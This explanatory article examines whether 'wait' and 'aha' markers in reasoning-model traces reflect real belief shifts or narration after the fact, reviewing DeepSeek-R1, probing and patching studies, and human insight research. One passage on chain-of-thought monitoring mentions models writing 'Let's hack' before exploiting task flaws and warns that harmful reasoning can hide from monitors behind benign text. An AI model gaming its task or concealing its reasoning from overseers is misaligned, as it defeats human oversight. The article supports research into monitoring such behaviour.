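# Do reasoning models' "aha" moments reflect sudden internal changes or after-the-fact narration?

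## What an "aha" moment is in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and one complete instance of it a trace. Traces read much like a person thinking aloud, with false starts, checks and second tries. They also contain many markers, which are short phrases such as "wait", "aha" or "let me re-evaluate" that look like the point where somebody notices something. Researchers disagree about whether anything changes abruptly inside the model when it writes a marker.

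The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its first reasoning models. One of them, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, with no preliminary round of training on worked examples. The paper prints a trace from a version of R1-Zero part-way through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and arrives at

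$$x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0.$$

After some lines that the paper leaves out, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate step by step, copies out the original equation and squares both sides.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model had learned to give a problem more thinking time by re-evaluating its first approach. They said the right incentives had been enough to produce this behavior without anyone programming it. They called it an aha moment for themselves as well as for the model. Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its responses grew much longer.

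The printed trace supports less than that. The quartic is correct and factors into $(x^2-x-a)(x^2+x+1-a)$. The positive root of the second factor is the only solution to the problem, so the model only needed to factor the quartic to get the answer when it broke off. If there was a mistake to notice, it is in the missing lines. After the "aha", the model starts repeating its initial squaring, and the printed trace stops before any answer.

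### An event in a trace, or a change during training

DeepSeek's account makes two claims without separating them. The first is that the model realized, at a particular line in a single trace, that it should try again. The second is that the model picked up the habit of trying again at some point during thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning.

Later papers differ on whether the phrase refers to a change during training or an event within a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) uses it to mean that a model develops the ability to reconsider earlier text during training. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses it for a local pattern of revision or redirection within a trace, signaled by "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) uses it for a point in one chain of thought where the model drops a failing strategy for one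 that works, although the paper's formal definition also compares saved versions of the model from different stages of training. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts whole models into "aha" and "no-aha" kinds.

Only the within-trace sense raises the question of whether a model changes suddenly while it is working. The training sense is still relevant, because "wait" becomes common as models learn to reason. The argument that the word must therefore be a sign of reasoning has held up poorly.

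The first challenge came within weeks, in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The group put 500 mathematics questions to several base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no reinforcement learning. Phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" appeared in every model family tested except Llama. In one small model examined more closely, most of these phrases appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer. The same group then tested the base model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait", and in one response, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking" (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*; Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but responses with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

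In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) have since traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that didn't use the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

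Models learn to write "wait" mostly from training text. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a late stage of text-prediction training whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled it. The comparison is observational and covers models of up to 32 billion parameters on English mathematics, so it can't rule out that much larger runs behave differently. It does show that a model can become far better at mathematics without writing "wait", and that a model can pick up the word from its training text.

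Marker counts also depend on which words are included. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list in the pilot study because the word does not necessarily signal reflection. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) included it in a list of 17 terms, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of what it counted as reflection. A reported rate of reflection may therefore mostly measure how often a model writes "wait".

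None of this shows what happens within a trace. A word the model learned from its training text could still appear exactly where its reasoning changes.

### How a model writes a trace

A model writes one token at a time. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which a stack of layers updates in turn. At each layer, the model also uses the hidden states it has stored for earlier tokens. It uses the top layer's hidden state for the latest token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

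Reasoning models pick each word by random sampling, so when "wait" appears, its probability may have been 90% or 9%. There will be other places where the word could easily have appeared but didn't. What looks like a decision to stop and reconsider may therefore be partly chance.

Within the network, a later token can use the stored states of earlier tokens, but information can't pass from a higher layer back to a lower one unless the model writes a token and reads it in again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which then serves as working memory. Shorter computations don't have to. A model could therefore settle on a new answer some time before the text mentions it, or it could need the written steps to get there.

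The model computes new hidden states for every token, so its internal state changes at every step. A claim of sudden insight therefore requires a change that is large compared with those at neighbouring steps.

### What the training rewards

Training rewarded R1-Zero for giving a correct final answer and for following the required format, which placed its reasoning between a pair of tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

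The arithmetic is simple. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. The training algorithm then computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and, as Liu and colleagues set out, applies that one number to every token in the response. Suppose eight responses include two correct ones, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a correct response contains "wait, I made a mistake" at a point where there was no mistake, that sentence gets the same +1.73 as the algebra that produced the answer.

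Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, peer-reviewed the version of the DeepSeek paper published in Nature. He told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that tangents and dead ends are rewarded along with everything else, so he finds it strange to conclude that the model has learned something about the process. He is plainly right about any single response. Over many thousands of responses, though, a phrase that tends to lead to correct answers will receive more reward than one that doesn't, and training can favour it for that reason. The reward doesn't depend on whether the phrase is true, so a false "I see an error" that sets off a worthwhile check is rewarded as much as a true one.

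### Why anyone should care

People read traces to find out how a model got its answer, and they increasingly build software to do it. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommend research into automated monitors that scan traces for signs of misbehaviour. They point to models that have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. They also warn that traces are incomplete, and that harmful reasoning could stay in the hidden states while the text looks benign.

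Someone who reads a marker such as "wait, that's wrong" and then a new answer will naturally suppose that the model found an error and changed its answer because of it. If the model had settled on the new answer a page earlier, that reader is mistaken about how the change happened. Methods that count markers as signs of doubt have the same problem.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is less troubled. He told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. That seems fair for a proof that a mathematician can check, since the proof can be judged without the trace. It is a weaker reply when nobody can easily check the answer and the trace is most of the available evidence.

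### Three questions, and the tools for answering them

Take a trace that heads towards the answer 12, writes "wait", and ends at 15. Asking whether the "aha" was real bundles together three questions about it:

- Did anything change abruptly inside? At any point in the trace the model has an answer belief, a set of probabilities over possible final answers. It might jump from 12 to 15 in one step (a belief shift), drift over thirty steps, or favour 15 from the first line.
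- If there was a jump, did "wait" fall at the same place, or before it, or well after?
- Did "wait", or the text after it, do any work? Without them, would the model still have ended at 15?

The answers can vary independently. The model's belief might jump ten steps before the "wait", and the written check might still keep the model from returning to 12. Or "wait" might be only a habitual word, with no jump in belief, and the extra text might still help by giving the model more steps in which to compute. The main accounts of the phrase differ on which combination to expect.

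Reading the text more closely won't show whether an "aha" moment reflects a sudden internal change or after-the-fact narration. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate surface signals of reconsideration from substantive revisions. To count as substantive, a revision needed an identifiable trigger, a change to the core of the reasoning and support in the evidence. Across eleven models solving picture puzzles, between 14.7% and 67.2% of the candidate moments qualified. This filter is useful, but it classifies behaviour, and Guo and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume the text matches the underlying computation.

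Researchers need other methods to study what happens inside the model. The simplest is forced answering, in which they cut the trace just before "wait" and make the model answer immediately to see whether it gives 12 or 15. They can also use a probe, a small classifier they train on hidden states from many traces to predict something such as the eventual answer. If the probe predicts 15 three lines before the text mentions it, the hidden states already contained that information, though the model may not have been using it.

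Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. With $p_t(v)$ as the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, it is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

An even split between "wait" and "so" gives an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Yang and colleagues used a related measure, the average probability of the tokens in a sentence, and found that self-reflective sentences tended to score low. However, entropy is also high when the split is between "so" and "therefore", even if the model is certain of the answer.

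Those three methods show what the model is inclined to do or what its states contain. To find out what causes its behavior, researchers have to change something inside the model. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states as the model writes. For example, they might strengthen a direction associated with "wait" and count how often the model then rechecks its work. In patching, they copy hidden states from one run into another, such as from the run that ended at 15 into one heading for 12, and see whether the answer changes.

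Probes, steering and patching need access to a model's hidden states, so the experiments rely heavily on models with public weights, many of them small. Outsiders can't even read the raw reasoning text of the leading commercial systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' unedited chains of thought private, according to Quanta Magazine. Bubeck has already dismissed one well-known critique of AI reasoning as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta, including critics, accepted that negative findings from smaller open models may not always apply to the newest ones.

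## Four accounts of what the phrase means, and what each predicts

Take again the trace that heads towards 12, writes "wait" and ends at 15. Explanations of such traces mostly come down to four accounts, which differ over when the model's answer belief changes:

- Report: the belief changes at "wait", and the word announces the change.
- Late report: the belief changed some lines earlier, and the word narrates something already over.
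- Empty phrase: no sudden change happens, and the model writes the word out of habit.
- Trigger: the belief hasn't changed yet. The word opens a re-examination, which may or may not change it.

Researchers don't use these four labels themselves, and several of their findings fit more than one account.

### Report and late report

The best case for the report account comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), even though the paper argues that models often go on writing out their deliberations long after they have become confident of an answer. Phrases such as "aha" and "wait" were less common in responses where the model was confident from the start, and Boppana and colleagues concluded that such phrases "track genuine uncertainty". If the phrases were also just for show, they should have been equally common in those responses.

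That finding is about whole responses, though, and a response can contain a large belief shift and a "wait" forty steps apart. When the same group compared the timing step by step, the results were mixed. For one model on easier questions, written reconsiderations tended to come after belief shifts, as the late-report account predicts.

A late report is easy to imagine in a system that writes one word at a time. By the time the hidden states favour 15, the text may be halfway through an argument for 12. The text then has to switch from 12 to 15, and "wait" is an easy way to do that.

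The line between the two accounts is a bit arbitrary. A model samples "wait" from probabilities it has already computed, so any change the word reflects must come at least slightly before it. "At the marker" can only mean that the change happens in the same step as the word, and "late" means that the word comes several steps after the change.

### The empty phrase

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make the strongest case that a marker can have almost no causal effect on the model's answer. They argue that the same is true of many steps models write, including ones in which the model appears to check its own work. A model can write out a correct check and then answer as if the check weren't there.

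d'Aliberti and Ribeiro come close to this view when they call mid-trace changes of strategy "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". But a symptom is a symptom of something. A model that wobbles between 12 and 15, writing "wait" at each turn, really is changing its belief, just not for a good reason. Their main argument is that these changes rarely help, and they acknowledge that they did not examine hidden states. Their view therefore leaves the timing open.

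People use "post-hoc narration" for both late reports and empty phrases, which causes confusion. A reader of a late report is right that the model changed its answer and wrong only about where. Someone investigating the change could look for its cause a few lines earlier. An empty phrase doesn't correspond to any sudden change. Counting late reports would give a fair estimate of how often a model changes its answer, whereas counting empty phrases would only measure its writing style.

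Evidence that a written check is decorative can't distinguish a late report from an empty "wait", because on both accounts the text after "wait" has little effect on the answer. Forcing the model to answer at several points before "wait" can distinguish them. If "wait" is a late report, the forced answer switches from 12 to 15 some lines before the word appears. If it is empty, there is no sudden switch. The model may favour 15 from the first line, or it may stay with 12 throughout, even after the "check". The answer may also drift slowly from 12 to 15, in which case the model did change its answer, but there was no sudden event for an "aha" to describe.

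### The trigger

On the trigger account, "wait" is closer to "let me check" than to "I see". The evidence comes from *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025), which identified features in the hidden states just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Strengthening some of these features made the model restart the problem, express doubt or double-check its work.

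Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, connect the word to low confidence. They found a direction in the hidden states that separates high from low stated confidence. When they pushed a model's hidden states towards low confidence along this direction just after it had proposed an answer, it became more likely to continue with a word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". After re-examining an answer, models mostly propose the same one again.

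Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word itself. Low confidence could produce both the "wait" and the checking that follows, in which case the word would be an early sign of the re-examination, not its cause. Some evidence suggests that added words can improve performance. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that models did better on mathematics when given a second attempt with an instruction to reconsider. But a second attempt with two sentences of instruction is a much bigger intervention than one "wait" in the middle of a trace.

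### Sudden insight in people, and mistaken reports of it

Psychologists studying human insight had to separate the same things: whether a solution arrives suddenly, and whether the solver can say what produced it.

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, measured suddenness by asking people to rate how close they felt to a solution as they worked. In their second experiment, students worked on school algebra problems and classic insight puzzles, with four minutes for each. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the students had to find the day when the lilies cover half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, the students marked their rating on a line running from "cold" to "hot".

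The ratings climbed gradually in the last minute before a correct answer on the algebra problems, but barely rose on the insight puzzles until the solution came. The difference was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between problem type and how gradually the ratings rose (zero would mean no relationship). The students could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions for the insight puzzles were no better than chance.

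Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern of flat ratings followed by a jump. The definition is attractive for research on models because it doesn't depend on anyone saying "aha". It requires repeated measurements before the solution, as does a claim about a belief shift.

However, the ratings measure feelings, and people may progress gradually without feeling it. The pattern also isn't universal. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) describes an experiment in which 51 people tried to work out magic tricks from short videos. Their ratings of how close they were to a solution did not differ between solutions they attributed to insight and other solutions.

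People are less reliable when they explain where an insight came from. For *Reasoning in Humans* (1931), Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked 61 students to tie the ends together. He was interested in one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Twenty-four students found this unaided. When the others got stuck, he walked past the central cord and set it swaying slightly, as if by accident. If that failed, he handed them a pair of pliers and told them the pliers were all they needed.

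Another 23 students found the pendulum after these hints, on average 42 seconds after the last one. Sixteen of them thought of the whole solution at once, and only one of those 16 said the swaying cord had helped. Eleven said Maier might have moved it but they hadn't paid attention, and four said they hadn't seen it move. The other seven students reached the solution in two stages, first swinging the cord and then adding a weight, and six of them credited the hint.

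To check whether people in the main experiment had only needed more time, Maier gave the problem to 55 others, with no hints and no time limit. Of those who found the pendulum solution, 80% did so within ten minutes, which was about when he began giving hints in the main experiment. Late solutions should therefore have been uncommon without help. He concluded that the sudden experience of the answer had crowded out whatever came just before it.

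He also added a decoy, a weight twirled on the end of a cord. Three people saw the twirling and later the swaying. They solved the problem only after the swaying, but all three credited the twirling.

In a 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson cited Maier's work, among other evidence, to argue that people have little ability to report accurately on their own mental processes. They also described studies in which bystanders were less likely to help someone in distress when more people were present, but consistently denied that the others had influenced them. Outsiders who heard the experiments described predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

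Nisbett and Wilson rely rather heavily on the decoy. They write that Maier had established that it was useless, but he wrote only that, on limited data from three people, it was far less effective than the swaying cord. The main result is better supported, because Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) cite a 1990 replication of the unnoticed-hint effect. The wider thesis had critics early on, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's coverage of earlier research selective and incomplete.

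Maier's students could be right that the idea came suddenly and wrong about what prompted it. Similarly, a model's belief might jump exactly at "wait", and the model might then write "I forgot that $x$ must be positive" when something else caused the jump. The report account concerns timing, so showing that it holds for a trace wouldn't show that the reason given in the trace is the real one.

The comparison with people fails in one respect, because a model writes its explanation while it is still working on the problem, and even a mistaken explanation can change the answer. Maier's students explained themselves after they had solved the problem, when their explanations could no longer affect the solution.

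### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts predict different results when researchers measure or edit a trace. In the table, the "old" answer is the one the text was heading towards before the marker, and the "new" answer is the one it reaches afterwards, if the answer changes.

| Account | Timing of the belief shift | Hidden states before the marker | Effect of deleting the marker | Effect of altering the steps after it |
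|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | In the same step as the marker | Favour the old answer until that step | Small, because the change has already happened | Small if the model has settled on the new answer; larger if it has only dropped the old one |
| Late report | Several steps before the marker | Already favour the new answer while the text argues for the old one | Almost none | Small |
| Empty phrase | No sudden shift | Show no sudden change; usually favour the eventual answer already | Almost none | Almost none |
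| Trigger | After the marker, if at all | Favour the old answer, probably with low confidence | Fewer re-examinations and fewer changed answers | Large where the re-examination decides the answer |

The report, late report and trigger accounts can be told apart mainly by timing. Deleting the marker should have a large effect only if the marker is a trigger, but this test is hard to run cleanly. After "wait" is deleted, the model continues from the same low-confidence state and may simply write "hmm" and check anyway. If deletion makes no difference, that is evidence against the importance of the particular word, but it doesn't show that the checking had no effect.

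A check that confirms the original answer is also hard to classify. Suppose the model writes "wait", really does work through the problem again and confirms 12. Its belief never shifts, so timing alone can't distinguish the check from an empty phrase. To tell them apart, researchers can corrupt the earlier working and see whether a correct check recovers the right answer, as Zhao and colleagues do in one of their examples.

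The trigger account also doesn't require a sudden change. The phrase could start a re-examination that gradually moves the model's answer from 12 to 15 over twenty lines of algebra. The phrase would then have a large effect on the answer without marking a moment of insight.

Different models may use "wait" differently, and so may one model at different points in a single trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of the word by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. It labels the earlier ones "rethink" and the later ones "recall", with phrases such as "Wait, but let me double-check" typical of the second group. This sorting uses position alone, so a "wait" that comes before a jump did not necessarily cause it. But because the word appears on both sides of the jump, a single account of every occurrence is likely to be wrong.

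The useful question is how often each account holds, for which models and on what kinds of problem. Averages can hide the answer. Suppose belief shifts four steps before five of ten markers and four steps after the other five. The average shift falls exactly at the marker, which looks like good evidence for the report account, although that account is true of none of the ten.

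## Whether visible changes of course lead to better answers

If a model that writes "wait" and changes its approach has really noticed something, its answers should presumably improve. Researchers can test this on a huge scale because they need only the text and an answer key. In the largest attempt so far, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro collected over a million traces and found that answers were usually worse when the model had changed course. However, most of the overall gap they report comes from pooling very different tasks, and the rest is hard to interpret.

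### What counted as a change of course

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. They saved 20 checkpoints of each copy, one every 50 training steps. Each checkpoint answered every test question eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is), which produced 320,000 traces on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics only.

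A trace counted as containing a shift only if a program found a cue such as "wait", "actually", "scratch that" or "dead end", and OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged that the model had materially revised its plan. Unclear cases counted as no shift. The method misses strategy shifts without such cues, but these may be rare, since a hand check of 100 responses without cue words found none.

The judge, GPT-4o, is harder to assess. Six volunteers labelled 20 traces, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 18 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The volunteers' average kappa with each other was only 0.42, so people evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of course. Twenty traces is also a very small sample for checking a million labels.

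The paper prints one of the 20 traces. The problem gives two positive integers $a<b$ with greatest common divisor 210 and least common multiple $210^3$, and asks how many values $a$ can take (the answer is 8). The model leaves 7 out of the prime factors of 210 and gets $a=b=210$. It writes that this doesn't help because $a$ must be smaller than $b$, tries another approach, and concludes that there are infinitely many values. GPT-4o labelled this a shift, which seems fair because the model had reached a real contradiction, but its new answer was also wrong.

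D'Aliberti and Ribeiro's formal definition of an "aha" moment asks for more than a shift. Problem $q$ has an "aha" moment at checkpoint $k$ if, for every earlier checkpoint $i<k$,

$$P_i(\text{correct}\mid q)<\delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift}\mid q)<\delta_2,$$

and if, at checkpoint $k$ itself,

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid q,\text{shift})-P_k(\text{correct}\mid q)>\delta_3.$$

A problem qualifies if the model previously kept failing on it and rarely changed course, and the traces that change course now do better than the model's traces on it overall. All three thresholds default to 1/8, so with eight traces per problem, a single earlier success rules the problem out.

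For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the highest temperature, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that between 0.45% and 2.80% of problem–checkpoint pairs qualify, depending on the thresholds. Such events are probably uncommon in these runs, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable, because a single trace can be enough for a pair to qualify. In one printed example, the problem is to find the minimum of $\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac4c+\frac{16}d$ when four positive numbers sum to 1. Only one of the eight traces changed course, and only that trace reached the right answer, 64. It began with an argument that gave infinity as the answer, then switched to a standard inequality.

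Another printed example looks like a marking error. The problem asks for a sum of absolute values of integers, which can't be negative or a fraction, but the records count the model's answer of −1/27 as correct. The true answer is 27, so the marking program may have matched the last two digits. One table in the appendix also lists groups of qualifying pairs whose average gain is negative, although the third condition requires every pair to show a positive gain.

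### Most of the pooled gap comes from one puzzle

Across all the models they trained, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found shifts in 6.3% of traces. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report that traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. That looks devastating for the idea that changes of course are insights. The breakdown by task looks quite different (the counts of shifted traces follow from the published percentages):

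| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 (2.6%) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 (1.2%) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 (14.3%) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | about 55,300 (7.6%) | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, where the model solved only about 75 of 320,000 attempts. It almost always fails there whether or not it changes course, but it changes course far more often than on the other tasks, so the shifted group is full of failures that have nothing to do with shifting.

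A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that shifting made no difference at all, so that on each task the shifted traces were exactly as accurate as the others. The 8,500 mathematics traces would be right 32.7% of the time, the 1,000 crossword traces 9.6% of the time, and the 45,800 Rush Hour traces almost never. Together they would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{8{,}500\times 0.327+1{,}000\times 0.096+45{,}800\times 0.0002}{55{,}300}\approx 5.2\%.$$

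The pooled comparison would then show 5.2% against 16.4%, a gap of 11.2 points. So the mix of tasks accounts for about four-fifths of the reported 13.9-point gap. The paper gives a p-value below $10^{-1198}$ for the pooled difference, but that only rules out chance, not an uneven mix of tasks.

Rush Hour also inflates the frequency of shifts. Without it, the overall rate falls from 6.3% to about 2.8%.

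### What is left of the gap

The mathematics result can't be explained this way, since within that one task shifted traces were 14.4% accurate and the others 32.7%. But hard problems could produce both more shifts and more errors, so D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also compared traces for the same problem, using a regression with a separate term for each problem. On mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.3 points to 8.3 and remained statistically significant. On crosswords, shifted traces were 3.3 points more accurate, which could easily be chance ($p=0.26$). With the same method, shifted traces from the larger models also did worse on mathematics, by 8.3 points for the bigger Qwen and 5.3 for Llama.

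The size of the effect is uncertain. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro analysed each temperature separately for the small model, controlling for training stage instead, the estimates for mathematics ran from 0.3 to 6.2 points, all below the combined figure of 8.3. The crossword results are even less certain. In one table, shifted traces are ahead by 10.5 points before any controls, but in another, also covering all 83,200 crossword traces, they are behind by 6.2.

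Comparing traces for the same problem also leaves a more basic difficulty, which is that a model has more reason to change course when an attempt is going badly. For example, six of ten attempts at a problem might go smoothly and end in the right answer, while the other four run into a contradiction. If the model changes course in two of those four, it might recover in one of them and fail in both of the attempts where it presses on. Accuracy would then be 50% with a change of course and 75% without, so changing course would look harmful even though it rescued one attempt and ruined none. The useful comparison is among the four attempts that ran into trouble, but the regression can't make it because its data don't identify those attempts.

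The mathematics prompt also imposed a hard cap of 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned its method halfway had little room to finish with a new one. The shifts were not entirely spontaneous either, because the crossword prompt told the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and the mathematics prompt told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error.

These were small models that didn't improve much in training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 31% to 35% on mathematics, and Llama, which gained the most, went from 40% to 48%. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found no sign that shifts became more helpful as training went on, but with gains this small, such a change had little chance to appear. A far longer training run on a larger model could give a different result.

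The paper did test DeepSeek-R1, which should be its best evidence, but the reported numbers conflict. According to the text, R1 changed course in 0.00% to 0.25% of its MATH-500 traces, but the tables give a rate of about 5%. The tables also list R1's accuracy as 54.3% on traces where it didn't change course and 20.4% on traces where it did, while DeepSeek's own paper reported 97.3% for R1 on the same benchmark.

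A gap of that size suggests that R1 wasn't working normally. The most likely cause is the prompt, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro say they matched to the one for the small models. If that included the 750-token cap, R1 had to fit its reasoning into a fraction of its usual length. Strict marking may also have contributed, since answers had to match the key exactly after some tidying. Either way, R1 failed nearly half of the problems it normally solves, so the test is weak evidence of how it normally changes course.

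How often models change course also depends on the type of problem. Guo and colleagues gave ten models twelve problems of each type. They found 3 substantive changes in 120 traces on MATH-500, 38 in 119 on the harder AIME 2024, and 63 in 120 on picture puzzles. Models have little reason to change course on a problem they can solve directly.

### A forced second attempt

When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave a model its second attempt, they kept the same settings and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Its accuracy rose by 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 points on Rush Hour.

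On mathematics, the second attempt turned about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) into right ones and about 23% of the right answers (23,500) into wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points because there were about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with.

Llama's accuracy dropped from 44.2% to 40.0%. It corrected about 22% of its wrong answers but changed about 37% of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger Qwen's accuracy rose by 6 points, though on a much smaller sample.

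It isn't clear what produced these changes. The appendix describes the second attempt as a new query with the cue appended, but leaves unclear whether that query included the first attempt. If it didn't, the model was solving the problem again from scratch with two extra sentences in the prompt. If it did, the model was reviewing a draft and had another 750 tokens, which would help whenever the first attempt had reached the token limit.

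The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a second attempt without the cue. Resampling alone can't explain the small model's result, because two independent attempts at the same question have the same expected accuracy, so gains and losses should roughly cancel out. But if the model could see its first attempt, the benefit might have come from the extra room to reason and not from being told to reconsider. Three alternative wordings of the cue, such as "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", don't rule this out, because they all prompt the model to reconsider.

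D'Aliberti and Ribeiro argue that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. On the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, the second attempt raised accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 on the rest. But those traces also started with much lower accuracy (19.7% against 35.9%), which left more errors to fix. In a regression that controlled for this and for the particular problem, entropy made no clear difference to the second attempt ($p=0.15$). A smaller test with the three alternative wordings did find a strong relationship, so the question is open.

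### Better ideas that models find and then drop

Guo and colleagues use their AhaPro benchmark to follow what a model does with a new idea through the trace, which comparing whole traces can't show. The benchmark has 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase.

Guo and colleagues divide each trace into units and describe the state of the reasoning after each one as

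$$H_t=(A_t,E_t,V_t).$$

$A_t$ contains the answers under consideration, $E_t$ contains the clues in use and how the model interprets them, and $V_t$ records whether the clues support or contradict each answer. Annotators score each part from 0 to 1 against an answer key that also lists the evidence the puzzle needs. A state's quality is the average of the three scores.

One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considers "man-in-the-moon", which scores 0 for correctness, 0.5 for using the clues and 0.5 for fitting them, an average of 0.33. The model then writes "No, let us sound it out carefully", reads the picture as "M, A in E", and arrives at "Maine", which scores 1 on all three and remains its answer to the end. A few lines later it writes a similar phrase, "Let us reconsider", but repeats "Maine" for the same reasons, which doesn't count as a substantive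 change.

Models often fail to keep an improvement. Across the eleven models, between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better states reached during a substantive change were lost in later reasoning. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, losing only 3 of 39 states, and ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest, losing 653 of 1,084. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where a model explicitly identified a conflict between its answer and the clues, no effective revision followed.

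"Better" here means better according to the answer key, which the model doesn't have. A model that considers the right answer and rejects it has misjudged which option is right. This is a different failure from forgetting an insight, though both count as failing to keep a better state.

The traces differ so much that comparisons between models are risky. Kimi K3's traces averaged about 19,200 characters, GPT-5.5's 154 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 105. In Chinese, 105 characters is a few sentences, so the two GPT models' traces look like summaries of longer reasoning.

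The GPT models' recorded reasoning probably wasn't drawn from a hidden trace, because the configuration records show that Guo and colleagues ran both models with reasoning effort set to "none". Under the prompt previewed in the paper, the model had to put its "complete step-by-step reasoning" into one field of a structured reply, before the final answer. The benchmark's text for these two models is therefore a brief account written on request. Writing it may have helped the model reach its answer, or it may just explain an answer that was already likely. It isn't comparable with 19,000 characters of trial and error, and GPT-5.5's low rate of dropped ideas may mostly reflect how little it wrote.

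The labels are also limited because language models did much of the annotation. When Guo and colleagues measured agreement on 50 traces, the two annotators were Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, both of which were among the models being tested. The researchers also checked the method against 110 traces in which human reviewers had confirmed 62 effective revisions. Searching for reflective phrases flagged 85 passages, 37 of which were not effective revisions. The full method flagged 60, 11 of them wrongly.

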